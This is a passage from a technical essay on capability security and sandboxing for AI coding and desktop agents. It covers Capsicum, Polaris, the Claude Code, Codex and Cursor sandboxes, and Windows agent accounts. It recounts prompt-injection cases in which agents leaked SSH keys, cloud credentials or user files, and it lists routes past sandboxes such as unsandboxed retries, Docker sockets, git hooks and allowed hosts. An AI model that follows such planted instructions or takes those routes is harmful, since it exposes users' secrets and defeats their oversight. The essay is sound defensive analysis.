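At Tymshare, the customer gave the compiler the name BILL, and the compiler used its own license to open the file. In a capability system, the customer's shell would first open the output file with the customer's permissions, then pass the open file to the compiler. The compiler would write its debugging output to that file. The engineers would give the compiler a separate reference to STAT when they installed it, and the compiler would use that reference only for statistics.

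A customer who wanted to overwrite the billing records would now need a reference that permits writing to BILL. The shell can't open one with the customer's permissions, so the attempt fails before the compiler starts. The compiler doesn't have to check file names and no longer needs a license covering the whole directory.

*Capability Myths Demolished* attributes this protection to two properties. Programs have to select the authority they use, and they can't refer to a resource without having the authority to use it. The first property is not enough by itself, because a program could try each of its permissions until one worked, and it could then be fooled just as the compiler was. Under the second property, the compiler can't use the customer's file without using the customer's authority.

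*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) compares two Unix commands for copying a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes two file names to the program cp, which opens the files itself and therefore needs permission to open any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes their file descriptors to the program cat, which only needs to read one file and write to the other. Unix nevertheless runs both programs with all the permissions of the user's account.

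File descriptors are almost capabilities. According to *Capability Myths Demolished*, the main difference is that processes pass file descriptors to one another through sockets, and an access control list determines who can use a socket.

API tokens like the one at PocketOS are less like object capabilities than file descriptors are. A token authorises a request but doesn't specify which volume to delete, so the program has to name it separately. If an agent prints a token in a bug report, anyone who reads the report can use it, whereas a file descriptor's number is useless outside the process that holds the descriptor.

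### Narrowing a capability and taking it back

Attenuation means passing on a permission in a narrower form than one holds it. Let R(c) be the set of operations that capability c permits on its resource. A program that holds c can make a new capability c′ for the same resource, provided that

R(c′) ⊆ R(c).

A program that receives a capability can narrow it further before passing it on, but can't widen it. If a capability passes through several programs, the last one can do at most what the first could do with it. No administrator has to edit a list of permissions to narrow it.

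Removing operations from a capability doesn't always narrow it enough. Anderson (2017), in *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques*, points out that people want to share a single contact or let somebody else manage one calendar. If the address book is one file, read-only access still exposes every contact. The usual solution is a forwarder, a small piece of software that holds the full capability and passes on only certain requests. An agent could hold a reference to a forwarder that answers questions about one contact, but no reference to the file itself.

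A forwarder can also make access revocable, as Redell showed in 1974. Suppose a mail program wants to let an agent read the mailbox during one task:

1. The mail program creates a forwarder to the mailbox and a switch that controls it.
2. It gives the agent the forwarder and keeps the switch.
3. While the switch is on, the forwarder passes the agent's requests to the mailbox.
4. When the task ends, the mail program turns the switch off, and the forwarder stops working for the agent and for any program the agent shared it with.

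This simple version fails if the mailbox returns a direct reference to something inside it, such as a folder, because the agent could keep using that reference after its access to the mailbox is revoked. Miller describes a stronger version, called a membrane, which puts a forwarder around every reference that crosses in either direction. One switch turns off all the forwarders. Plain data crosses without a forwarder, since revoking access can't undo what the agent has already read.

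Capability systems can revoke access, although for years researchers cited proofs that they couldn't. Miller and Shapiro (2003), in *Paradigm Regained*, trace this mistake to analyses that considered only which program held a reference to what. They distinguish permission, which is direct access, from authority, which includes effects a program can cause through other programs. In the mailbox example, the agent never has permission to use the mailbox, but it has authority to read the mail through the forwarder until the switch ends that authority.

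### Why a child process starts with nothing

Miller lists the only four ways one object can get a reference to another. It can have the reference from the beginning, create the other object, receive the reference from its own creator, or be introduced to the other object by something that already holds references to both. A new process therefore starts with only what its parent chooses to give it.

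In Unix, by contrast, a child process gets its parent's account and open files unless someone prevents it. A developer who forgets to pass on a capability finds out when the child stops with an error, but forgetting to withhold a Unix permission breaks nothing, so the excess authority can go unnoticed for years.

In a capability system, the failing test might involve these grants, in addition to the system libraries that nearly every program needs:

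| Process | What it receives | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | The project folder, downloads from the package registry, the test command and a connection to its AI model | The program the developer uses to start it |
| Test command | The project folder, read-only, and an empty folder for temporary files | The agent |
| A package's installation script | The folder for that package | The agent |

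If a note in a package contains instructions to copy the developer's SSH key, the agent can't open the file, because it knows the file's usual name but has no reference to it. The test command and the installation script can't open it either, because all their references came from the agent. If the fault turns out to be in the neighbouring folder, something that already has access to that folder must give the agent a reference to it.

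### Capsicum

Capsicum added capabilities to FreeBSD, a Unix system, without changing how existing programs worked. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) describes a capability mode that a process enters with a single system call and can't leave, and that all its descendants inherit. The kernel refuses requests from these processes to open files by ordinary path, find other processes by number or contact network addresses. They can work only through descriptors they already hold or later receive, and they can't gain privileges by running a set-user-ID program.

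Capsicum also lets a program limit a descriptor to a chosen subset of about 60 rights. This is useful even for read-only descriptors, which ordinarily permit more than reading, such as changing who else may open the file. A descriptor for a folder gives access to everything beneath it. To keep a process within that folder, the kernel rejects any path containing "..", the symbol for the folder above. This blocks some harmless paths too, but without the rule, two cooperating processes could get outside the folder by rearranging folders while the kernel checks a path.

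A process that enters capability mode keeps access to everything it has already opened. When the researchers adapted tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic with a history of security flaws, they added two lines to put its riskiest code into capability mode. The program could still read the user's key presses through the terminal, so they narrowed that descriptor as well. Looking up the names of computers also stopped working, because a system library didn't open its settings file until the first lookup, when capability mode already prevented it from doing so. They fixed this by sending lookups to a separate service.

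Capsicum's library can create a new process for a program, clear its memory and close every descriptor that the developer hasn't listed. Adapting the compression tool gzip to use it took Watson and colleagues 409 lines of code, about 16% of the program's original size. Each run took about 2.4 milliseconds longer. The compression setting initially didn't reach the new process, which made gzip appear faster.

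Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, needed about 100 lines of code to use Capsicum. Its Windows sandbox had over 22,000 lines at the time, and one of its Linux sandboxes had over 11,000. This comparison somewhat overstates Capsicum's advantage, because Chromium's developers had already divided the browser into separate processes. Another Linux sandbox took only 200 lines, but it let the processes that handled web pages read all the files in the system's main configuration folder.

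Speed is a minor obstacle, since checking a capability added about 0.06 microseconds to an operation. Watson and colleagues consider the programmer's work the largest problem. The programmer has to divide a program into parts, find out what each part needs and debug the result.

### Polaris and the powerbox

Researchers at Hewlett-Packard built Polaris for Windows XP in the mid-2000s to restrict unmodified programs. It ran each protected application in a separate account that could use the application's own files and little else. When the user double-clicked a spreadsheet, Polaris copied it to a folder that the restricted account could use, started Excel in that account and kept the copy and the original in sync. A malicious macro (a small program inside a document) could damage that spreadsheet but couldn't read the user's other files. According to Miller, people who used Polaris regularly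 left macros on.

Users also open files after an application has started. When an application displayed its Open dialog, Polaris replaced it with one from a trusted process, called a powerbox, that had access to all the user's files. The user picked a file as usual, and the powerbox made only that file available to the application. The user had to choose a file anyway, so Polaris didn't need a second dialog to ask for permission.

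The macOS open panel works this way for apps that run in Apple's sandbox, and Apple also uses the name Powerbox. A separate process outside the app's sandbox displays the panel. When the user picks a file, macOS extends the sandbox to include it, normally until the app quits. If the user picks a folder, the app can use everything in it. Terminal doesn't run in this sandbox, so it can open most files without a panel, using the account's permissions.

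A few dozen people tried Polaris, most of them at Hewlett-Packard. One executive used it for several days before learning about it, which suggests it was unobtrusive. The trial had no comparison group, so it is weak evidence of how many attacks Polaris stopped. Polaris didn't restrict the network, so a malicious macro could have sent the open document to anyone. Spreadsheets that drew figures from other spreadsheets worked poorly, because the user had picked only the first one. A coding agent has the same difficulty when the cause of a failing test is in another folder.

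### User-driven access control

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended the powerbox idea to cameras, location, text messages and the clipboard. In this design, an app leaves space in its window for a button that belongs to a trusted part of the system. If the user clicks the camera button, the trusted part takes one picture and gives it to the app. The app doesn't control the camera, so it can't delay the picture until the camera is pointing at something else.

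The design has to prevent apps from tricking people into clicking. An app can't draw over the button, and the button works only after it has been fully visible in one place for 200 milliseconds. The system also accepts clicks and keystrokes only from physical devices, so an app can't press its own button.

In one of several evaluations, the researchers reviewed 631 known vulnerabilities in Chrome and Firefox and identified those that involved access to the user's data and devices. By their own assessment, the design would have prevented 36 of the 44 in Chrome and 25 of the 26 in Firefox. It wouldn't have helped with most of the 631, which were problems such as memory errors.

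In a survey of 186 people, most thought that apps shouldn't be able to use the camera, the user's location or text messaging before the user pressed the relevant button. Over 40% of the 139 people in an earlier survey wrongly believed that apps could read the clipboard only when the user pasted something.

They also examined 100 popular Android apps from November 2011. In 91 of them, a user action could directly trigger every use of a sensitive resource that the app needed for its purpose. Some of the other nine needed access on a schedule, for example to back up files, and others only displayed information that another app could show in their place. Only five apps needed permanent access, but Android had given all 100 permanent access to whatever they requested at installation.

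This research used an experimental operating system, and later projects tried to bring the approach to ordinary computers. *Overhaul* (Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda, 2016) describes input-driven access control for traditional desktop systems, and *AUDACIOUS* (Ringer, Grossman and Roesner, 2016) describes a version for unmodified operating systems.

All these designs assume that a click shows what the user wants. Agents that click and type on the user's behalf undermine that assumption. If the system accepts only physical input, the agent can't grant itself permissions, but the user has to be there to click. If it also accepts simulated input, an agent that controls the screen could open the file dialog, select the SSH key and give itself permission to read it.

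### Objections from practice

Most existing programs expect to open files by name. Developers can limit such a program from outside, as Polaris did, but Miller concedes that they can't make it divide its permissions among its own parts. Every macro and library inside Excel still has all of Excel's permissions. Coding agents depend heavily on such programs, including compilers and package managers, which may open hundreds of files in one run.

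Folder capabilities are a reasonable compromise. If a launcher supplies the project folder and the system's libraries, programs can find files inside them by name, although some programs still need changes. These grants are coarser, however, because an agent with the project folder can read everything in it, including any password somebody left there. Watson and colleagues also discuss a shell that opens files for the commands it runs and sandboxes each command, which could leave simple tools almost unchanged.

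A second objection is that users can't select every file an agent will need. Polaris partly addressed this by giving each application its program files, fonts and libraries in advance. The Android results are also encouraging, but those apps mostly did one thing each time the user pressed a button. People give work to agents to avoid directing each step, and the files that work will involve aren't known at the start.

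*User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* recommends separate authorisation for background access, and suggests that the best time to ask may be when the app starts. For a coding agent, the user could pick the project folder at the start, and the agent could request others as needed. That works well if the first choice covers most of the job. If an agent running overnight needs another folder, it has to wait for the user, unless the user granted more access beforehand than the job was likely to need.

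Developers must also plan for revocation. If a program gives an agent a direct reference to the mailbox, the program can't revoke that access later by adding a forwarder. Jerry Leichter complained in a 2015 mailing-list exchange that *Capability Myths Demolished* answers objections by extending the capability model. The criticism is fair in practice, because someone has to build the extension before it can help. But Unix has a similar gap, because changing a file's permissions doesn't stop a process that already has the file open from using it.

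Forwarders also make access harder to audit. With an access control list, an administrator can see which accounts may use a file. A list of the programs that hold direct references to a mailbox would leave out any agent that reads it through a forwarder. To show a user which agents can read their mail, the system would need to record forwarders too. Miller acknowledges that careful programmers can use forwarders to defeat a security officer's attempt to find out who has access. Capsicum's rules are also hard to audit because they are part of each program's code and nobody can read them in one place.

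### Combining two capabilities

Suppose a user asks an agent to go through the day's mail and answer anything urgent. The agent needs one capability to read the mailbox and another to send messages. Neither capability alone lets an outsider see the user's mail. But an agent with both can copy text from the mailbox into an outgoing message, and a malicious message in the mailbox may cause it to do so. The system would allow this, because the agent has a valid capability for each step.

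Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission from authority. An agent with permission to read mail and permission to send messages has the authority to disclose the mail. If an agent can read m sources and write to n destinations, it can move data along m × n routes. Ten sources and five destinations give 50 routes, of which a task may need only one or two. Removing a source or destination that the task doesn't need reduces the number of routes, but the agent can still move data from any remaining source to any remaining destination.

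Miller considered email programs the worst case of this problem among the programs people ordinarily use. Even the least authority they need includes "a dangerous combination of authorities". He proposed dividing the program into modules with separate capabilities, so that a mathematics library, for instance, couldn't read the address book or send messages.

The remedy is harder to apply to an agent, because the same model reads the mail and writes the replies. A developer could use one agent to read the mail and another to send replies, but the second agent needs information about what to write. If the first agent passes it a summary, that summary can contain both private information and malicious instructions.

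Attenuation works better when the user knows the destination in advance. If the user wants only a summary of the mail, a forwarder can deliver messages only to the user's own address. In the failing-test example, the agent can read the project and contact the package registry, so it could leak code by putting pieces of it into the names of packages it requests. A forwarder that fetches only the packages already on the project's list would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from adding a new package to fix the test.

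Limiting the recipients doesn't solve the original mail task. An urgent message may come from a stranger, and the agent has to reply to that stranger even though they may be the attacker. Whether the reply is safe depends on what the agent puts in it. Roesner and colleagues left this problem out of their design, noting that an app that already has the user's data can send it over the network. They pointed to methods that track where data goes, which researchers have since applied to the tools that agents use.

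## Sandboxes built into coding agents

Since most existing programs aren't designed to work with capabilities, several coding agents run unmodified commands in a sandbox. A sandboxed command still runs under the user's account, but the operating system also checks its requests against a second, stricter set of limits.

### How the limits reach every child process

A process passes its limits on to its children just as it passes on its account number. If the developer's agent runs the failing test in a sandbox, roughly this happens:

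1. The model chooses the test command.
2. The agent's software consults its settings to find out which folders the command may change and which internet hosts it may contact.
3. The software starts a helper program, which has the operating system apply these limits and then runs the test command under them.
4. Every program that the test starts has the same limits. It can add more, but it can't remove any.

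The kernel enforces these limits, so unlike rules in the agent's own code, they still apply after a process calls exec to run another program. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists git, package managers and test runners among the programs that inherit the limits in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

In the notation used earlier, let S be the set of operation and resource pairs that the sandbox allows. A sandboxed command can use only P(u) ∩ S, so

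excess authority = (P(u) ∩ S) − N(t).

Making S smaller reduces the excess, but if S leaves out something in N(t), the test fails.

Programs that were already running don't inherit a sandbox's restrictions. Docker, a tool for running software in containers, relies on a background service with broad permissions. A sandboxed command that can reach this service can have it start a process outside the sandbox. Anthropic therefore warns that giving sandboxed commands access to Docker's socket effectively gives them control of the host machine. Pirch and colleagues had a related problem when they monitored agents' processes. Docker's service started processes under a different parent, so they had to watch for Docker commands separately.

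The SSH agent is another program of this kind, as is any macOS app that accepts Apple Events, the messages that apps use to control one another. The sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, blocks Apple Events by default because a command could use them to launch an app that runs outside the sandbox.

### Seatbelt, bubblewrap, seccomp and Landlock

macOS has a built-in sandbox called Seatbelt. The agent's software gives it a profile, which is a list of rules about what a process may do, and macOS refuses any request that breaks them. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* points out that Chrome and Apple's own system apps rely on Seatbelt too.

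On Linux, agents combine several smaller tools. One is Bubblewrap, which starts a command in new namespaces that give it its own view of the machine's files, processes and network. Codex uses Bubblewrap to give commands read-only access to the whole disk, except for the project folders, which are writable (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*). The command also gets its own list of processes, so a badly written test cannot shut down the developer's editor.

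Seccomp filters system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. It can block a whole type of request, such as opening a network connection, but it can't allow one file and refuse another because it can't read the file names. Codex also sets a flag that stops the command and any processes it starts from gaining privileges through set-user-ID programs such as sudo.

Landlock, a newer part of the Linux kernel, controls access to particular files and folders. A process can use it to restrict what it and its descendants may do in each folder, without administrator privileges. Cursor uses Landlock together with seccomp. Codex keeps Landlock as a fallback for machines where bubblewrap doesn't work. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, when Codex uses this fallback, it refuses any combination of rules that it can't enforce.

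Bubblewrap doesn't work everywhere because some Linux systems restrict namespaces. On Ubuntu 24.04, for example, an administrator may have to add a security profile first. If a component is missing or the system is unsupported, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox by default, although a setting makes it exit instead. A user who turned the sandbox on and didn't check could wrongly believe it was working.

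Windows has none of these four mechanisms. Claude Code's sandbox works there only inside WSL2, a Linux system that runs within Windows. Codex also has a native Windows sandbox. Its stronger mode can use separate low-privilege accounts and firewall rules.

### The network proxy

The kernel can cut a process off from the network, but it doesn't filter connections by website name. To allow some sites and block others, agents use a proxy, a program that runs outside the sandbox and makes connections for other programs.

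In Claude Code, the kernel blocks a sandboxed command from reaching the internet except through a proxy. If the command tries to download a package, it sends the proxy the registry's host name. The proxy checks the name against its list of allowed hosts, which starts empty. If the host isn't on the list, the user normally decides whether to allow it.

Codex has three network modes, according to Vaughan. In the first, a command has no network access, even to other programs on the same machine. In the second, a seccomp filter blocks direct connections, and traffic has to go through a proxy. The third doesn't restrict network access. Users can end up in the third mode by accident, because turning on network access doesn't turn on the proxy. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that commands can then contact any host until the user enables the proxy.

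A proxy works only for programs that support one. Plain SSH and most database tools don't, so in Claude Code's sandbox they can't connect even to an allowed host. The user can exclude such a tool from the sandbox, but it then runs with the user's full permissions. Excluding a script in the project folder is especially risky, because the agent can edit the script and then run it outside the sandbox.

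The proxy also relies on the host name the program supplies. By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt the traffic, and Anthropic warns that a program could disguise its real destination.

Some proxies also keep credentials away from the agent. Claude Code can give a sandboxed command a placeholder instead of a password, and the proxy inserts the real password into requests to hosts the user has chosen. This requires the user to turn on an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. As with the SSH agent, the command can use the password but can't copy it. At PocketOS, an agent with a placeholder for the Railway token could still have deleted the database if Railway had been an allowed host.

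A proxy that parses requests can also narrow what an agent can do with a credential. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes such a proxy for the version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers. When the agent sends code to GitHub, the proxy attaches the real credential only after checking that the code is going to the branch the user configured. However, someone had to write this check specifically for git.

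### Defaults in four products

The table compares Claude Code, Codex and two code editors with built-in agents, Cursor and Zed. It is based on Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, OpenAI's from June and July, Cursor's from July and August, and a 2026 announcement by Zed.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes | For supported commands in Auto-review mode | Yes |
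| Commands can read | Nearly the whole disk | The whole disk | The whole disk, unless the user limits it | The default rules don't limit reading |
| Commands can change | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders | Project folders |
| Network | None until someone allows a host | Off | Off until settings open it | Off |
| Kernel enforces | Limits on shell commands and their children | Limits on shell commands and their children | Limits on shell commands and their children | Limits on terminal commands |
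| Agent's software enforces | Rules for its own file and web tools; approvals | Approvals, including for MCP tools | Limits on the agent's own file reading; approvals | Approvals for extra access |
| Who can widen the limits | The user, and often the project's settings files; an administrator can lock some limits | The user, or a reviewing model if the user chooses one; an administrator can restrict the options | The user and the project's settings file, within a team administrator's rules | The user, when the agent requests it |

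The four products restrict writing files much more than reading them. A coding agent has to read compilers, libraries and settings from all over the disk, and a list of every location it might need would be long and easy to get wrong. By default, though, a test run in the sandbox can read the developer's SSH key, so the network limit has to keep the key from leaving the machine.

File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic explains that without network limits, an agent could send out SSH keys, and that without file limits, it could alter the system to regain network access. For instance, if a command could edit a shell startup file, the next terminal the developer opened would run the agent's additions outside the sandbox.

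For the same reason, these products protect some files inside the project folder. A git hook is a script that git runs automatically, for example whenever somebody saves a change. If an agent could write one, the script could run outside the sandbox when the developer used git in an ordinary terminal. Zed's agent can request other extra permissions, but not permission to write to the folder where git keeps its hooks. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor also protect their own settings files, since a command that could edit them might be able to give itself more access.

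The kernel limits in Claude Code apply only to commands. The agent's own tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox, and so do local MCP servers. A user who blocks the SSH folder in the sandbox settings stops commands from reading it, but the agent's file-reading tool follows different rules and could still open it. If the user wants one boundary around everything, Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code inside Anthropic's sandbox software or a container. Cursor's setting for reading outside the project is easier to understand because, according to Cursor, it covers both sandboxed commands and the agent's own file reading.

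An agent can also request to run a command outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, if a command fails because of the sandbox, the model may retry it without one. The user usually has to approve the retry, but a rule the user wrote earlier to allow the command without a prompt also approves it. Someone who wrote such a rule for a download tool may not expect it to lift the sandbox too. A strict mode turns these retries off.

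Cursor relies on a model, called a classifier, to judge whether commands that can't run in the sandbox are acceptable. According to a copy of Cursor's documentation published by Tech Dev Notes (2026), the classifier can allow the command, tell the agent to try something else, or have the user decide.

Project settings need particular care because a project downloaded from the internet includes settings files that a stranger may have written. Claude Code lets these files loosen some parts of the sandbox, but not turn off the file limits altogether. If an administrator requires the sandbox, Claude Code ignores project settings that would loosen it. Cursor combines the lists of extra folders from the user, the project and the administrator, so any of the three lists can expand what commands may read or change. If any of the three sources blocks a network host, the block overrides any setting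 that allows it.

In its account of how it uses Codex, OpenAI says its administrator rules let staff run the agent only in read-only mode or in a mode that confines changes to chosen folders. Staff also need approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar site.

### What the measurements cover

In the best-known measurement, Anthropic's internal testing in 2025, Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, repeats the figure but doesn't give the number of users or tasks or the length of the test. Cursor reported that its sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two companies may have counted different things, so the figures don't show which sandbox is better.

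Prompts were bound to fall because the software stopped asking about commands that ran inside the sandbox. The size of the drop, 84%, suggests that most of what the agent had been asking about fit within one fixed set of limits, but it doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented. Anthropic also found that users approved about 93% of prompts, so many of the prompts that disappeared may have offered little protection.

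In a security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Most of the prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Training a model to distrust web pages doesn't help much here, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access are reliable in such cases. Under Claude Code's default sandbox settings, a command could still have read the credentials, but sending them to a new host would have needed approval.

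Pirch and colleagues carried out the most detailed independent test of sandboxing in these sources. They tested four general-purpose agents that users run on their own machines and can extend with add-ons: OpenClaw, the best known; IronClaw, which is designed primarily for security; Nanobot, which is deliberately small; and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container with extra restrictions.

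The researchers installed each agent in a virtual machine and restored it to the same starting state before every attack. A monitor in the kernel recorded what the agent's processes did, so the team didn't have to trust the agent's own account. They tried 16 attacks and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. Five of the attacks tested sandboxing by trying to overwrite the agent's code, change its configuration, extract its hidden instructions, read its environment variables and collect stored credentials.

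| Agent | Sandbox during the test | Sandboxing attacks that worked, out of 5 | All attacks that worked, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | None | 5 | 16 |
| IronClaw | Around individual tools | 1 | 7 (4 didn't apply) |
| Nanobot | Turned on by the researchers | 0 | 7 (1 didn't apply) |
| NemoClaw | Around the whole agent | 1 | 11 |

The five attacks targeted things a sandbox should protect, and they mostly failed against agents that had one. Sandboxing doesn't explain the whole gap between OpenClaw and the rest, though, because the agents differ in many other ways. Nanobot got a perfect score, but its sandbox works only on Linux and is off by default. Pirch and colleagues attribute the failures in IronClaw and NemoClaw to small mistakes their developers made in applying the protection.

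Sandboxing did little against the other attacks. All four agents leaked one user's data to another and sent messages to people they shouldn't have contacted. A sandbox separates the agent from the machine, but it doesn't separate the data of two users who share the agent.

The researchers used one main model and repeated the attacks on IronClaw with two other models, which also carried out most of them. They left out coding agents because they considered them more tightly controlled. Their results therefore support sandboxing in general, but provide little evidence about how well Claude Code's or Codex's sandbox would resist attacks.

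Sandboxing commands and checking actions both add little delay compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its main model. Starting a command in a native sandbox, which uses the operating system's own restrictions, typically takes a few extra milliseconds. Checking actions with a second model is slower. In the trial by Hegelich and colleagues, fixed checks took a median of 31.5 microseconds per decision, and a small model running on the same machine took 142 milliseconds.

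### Limits that don't match the task

These sandboxes usually apply one set of limits to a session or project. If the developer allows the package registry while fixing the test, a later task in the same session, such as rewriting documentation, can use it too. If the developer accepts Claude Code's offer to remember the choice, the registry stays accessible in future sessions. S in the formula therefore grows whenever a task needs something new, and it usually doesn't shrink when the task ends.

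A few features set narrower limits. In Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, the model can list the hosts that one command needs. If the classifier approves, only that command can reach them, and only while it runs. Zed also describes its agent's extra permissions as temporary. The version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's servers first installs the necessary software, with network access and any secrets the user has supplied. Before the agent starts, it removes the secrets and, by default, turns off the network.

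That division would work for the failing test if the developer knew beforehand which packages the test needed. An agent that discovered a missing package halfway through would have to go back to the first phase or get network access.

Better rules are of limited use if the model isn't told what they are. In the forum thread *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working*, a user complained that Cursor kept prompting for approval even though its settings already allowed common sites. A reply explained that the model hadn't been told which sites were on the list, so it requested general network access. Cursor, whose approval prompt was a separate system from the host list, treated this as a request to exceed the limits.

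Secrets inside the project are harder to protect. Developers often keep passwords in a settings file in the project folder, and by default sandboxed commands can read everything there. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so users have to name each one. Codex can block commands from reading files whose names match a pattern, such as the common ending ".env". On Linux and Windows, Codex may have to search for matching files before the command starts, and files nested deeper than a limit the user sets may go unprotected.

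Blocking the file may also break the test. A test that connects to a database needs the password, and the sandbox can't let the test read it while hiding it from other code in the same process. The developer can instead give the test a password for an empty practice database. This is safer than any file rule, but the developer has to set it up by hand.

An allowed host can also receive data. Anthropic learned this from a flaw that outside researchers found in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Cowork's proxy had to allow connections to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account, and the proxy allowed the upload because its destination was approved.

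Anthropic now thinks of an allowed host as a capability, since allowing it gives the agent every function the host offers. It is a poor capability because it specifies the host but not the account. To fix this, Anthropic added a second proxy that rejects any request to Anthropic's servers that doesn't carry the user's own session token.

Few other hosts can have such a check, because the person running the sandbox doesn't control them. The default lists can also be long. Docker's *Local policy* describes a "Balanced" setting for its agent sandboxes that allows access to AI companies, package registries, code-hosting sites and common cloud services. It also allows access to Microsoft's cloud storage, where anybody can rent space. The setting blocks most of the internet, but an attacker could use a service on the list.

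Sandboxes can also have ordinary bugs. *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports that isolation gaps in several released agents have already been exploited.

### Containers and virtual machines

A native sandbox starts with the user's whole disk and blocks parts of it. A container starts with its own set of files, and the user adds folders from the computer. The container uses namespaces much as bubblewrap does, and it shares the computer's kernel. A virtual machine imitates a separate computer and has its own kernel, so a program that breaks through that kernel still has to get past the software running the virtual machine.

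| | Native sandbox | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | The computer's own | The computer's own, sometimes behind an extra layer | A separate one |
| Files at the start | The user's disk, minus what the rules block | The container's files, plus any folders the user adds | The virtual machine's files, plus any folders the user adds |
| Time to start | Milliseconds | Often a fraction of a second, longer the first time | Time to boot an operating system |
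| Extra work for the user | Adjusting rules when a command fails | Installing the project's tools again inside | Installing tools again, and giving up memory and disk space |

Some containers have an extra layer, a program such as gVisor that handles most system calls itself so that fewer reach the real kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor on its servers, where code from many customers runs on the same machines. For Cowork it chose a virtual machine, reasoning that office workers can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe. The user picks a folder, and commands in the virtual machine can't access the rest of the disk or the user's login credentials, which stay outside the virtual machine.

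Cowork can connect a folder as readable and writable, as writable without permission to delete, or as read-only. Tsai found no read-only option in macOS 27.3.

The virtual machine also caused problems. At first the whole agent ran inside it, so if the virtual machine failed to start, the user couldn't even get help from Claude. Anthropic moved the agent's main program out, so that only its commands run inside. It later moved local MCP servers out as well, partly because some needed to work with databases or other programs on the computer. Those servers now run like any other software the user installs. Companies also complained that their security software couldn't monitor what the agent was doing inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

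Stronger isolation protects the computer from the agent, but not anything the user puts in the sandbox with it. Cohen and Fogel compared 14 sandboxes and found a way for each type, including virtual machines, to fail. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs inside a container with its own sandbox turned off, a malicious project could still steal anything in the container, including the login that Codex uses.

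If the agent worked on the failing test in a virtual machine containing only the project folder, it could not reach the developer's SSH key, mail or browser profile. It could still read a password in the project's settings file and send it to any host the developer had allowed.

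## Separate accounts and containers for agents on Windows

A sandboxed coding agent still runs under its user's account. In October 2025, Microsoft announced a design for Windows 11 that instead gives each agent its own account. Microsoft later added Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which can also restrict an agent that still runs under the user's account.

### An account and a desktop for the agent

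Microsoft first applied the design to Copilot Actions, an agent that works in the user's apps by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), the agent runs under a separate standard account, which has no administrator rights. It works in an agent workspace, which Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes as a separate Windows session. The session has its own desktop, so the agent can click through one app while the user types in another, and it sees little of the user's activity.

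Microsoft considers a session more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations. When early testers shut the computer down, Windows sometimes warned them that someone else was still using it, because a second account was logged on.

Each agent has its own account and workspace, so the user can give one agent access to a folder without giving it to the others. Microsoft planned similar treatment for MCP servers, which normally run under the user's account. Windows keeps a registry of servers that agents can use. Microsoft (2025) wrote that, by default, the registry would list only servers that came in a signed package and declared the capabilities they needed. These requirements would let Windows contain the servers, for example by running them as an agent user. Developers could relax these checks for testing.

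### One file request under two accounts

Suppose the developer in the running example uses Windows and gives the failing test to an agent that has its own account. A note in a package persuades the agent to look for the developer's SSH key, which is in the developer's profile, the folder where Windows keeps a person's files and settings. The request goes roughly like this:

1. The agent's process asks Windows to open the key for reading.
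2. Windows examines the process's access token, which names the agent's account and the groups it belongs to.
3. Windows compares these with the key's access control list.
4. The list names the developer, but not the agent or any of its groups, so Windows refuses.

An agent started from the developer's terminal would have a copy of the developer's token, so Windows would let it open the key. Windows has long used the same check to keep two people who share a PC out of each other's files.

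| | Agent running as the developer | Agent with its own account |
|---|---|---|
| SSH key in the developer's profile | Windows opens it | Windows refuses |
| Report in the developer's Documents folder | Windows opens it | Windows opens it if the agent has access to the shared folders |
| File in the PC's public profile | Windows opens it | Windows opens it |
| Account in the log entry | The developer's | The agent's |

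A Windows agent account can't read the SSH key, but it may be able to read Documents and Desktop, where people keep tax returns and contracts. This is nearly the reverse of TCC on a Mac, where taking Full Disk Access away from Terminal protects the mail but leaves the SSH key readable.

An agent with a separate account doesn't start from the developer's shell, so it shouldn't receive the passwords in the shell's environment variables. Browsers usually store login sessions in the user's profile, outside the folders that Windows shares with agents, so a browser that the agent opens in its workspace should also start logged out.

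### Six folders and one switch

In the first preview build (November 2025), turning the feature on let agents read and change files in six folders of the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Users could withhold these folders only by turning the whole feature off. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Agent feature* (2025) drew attention to this access on November 18, during a wider backlash against Copilot.

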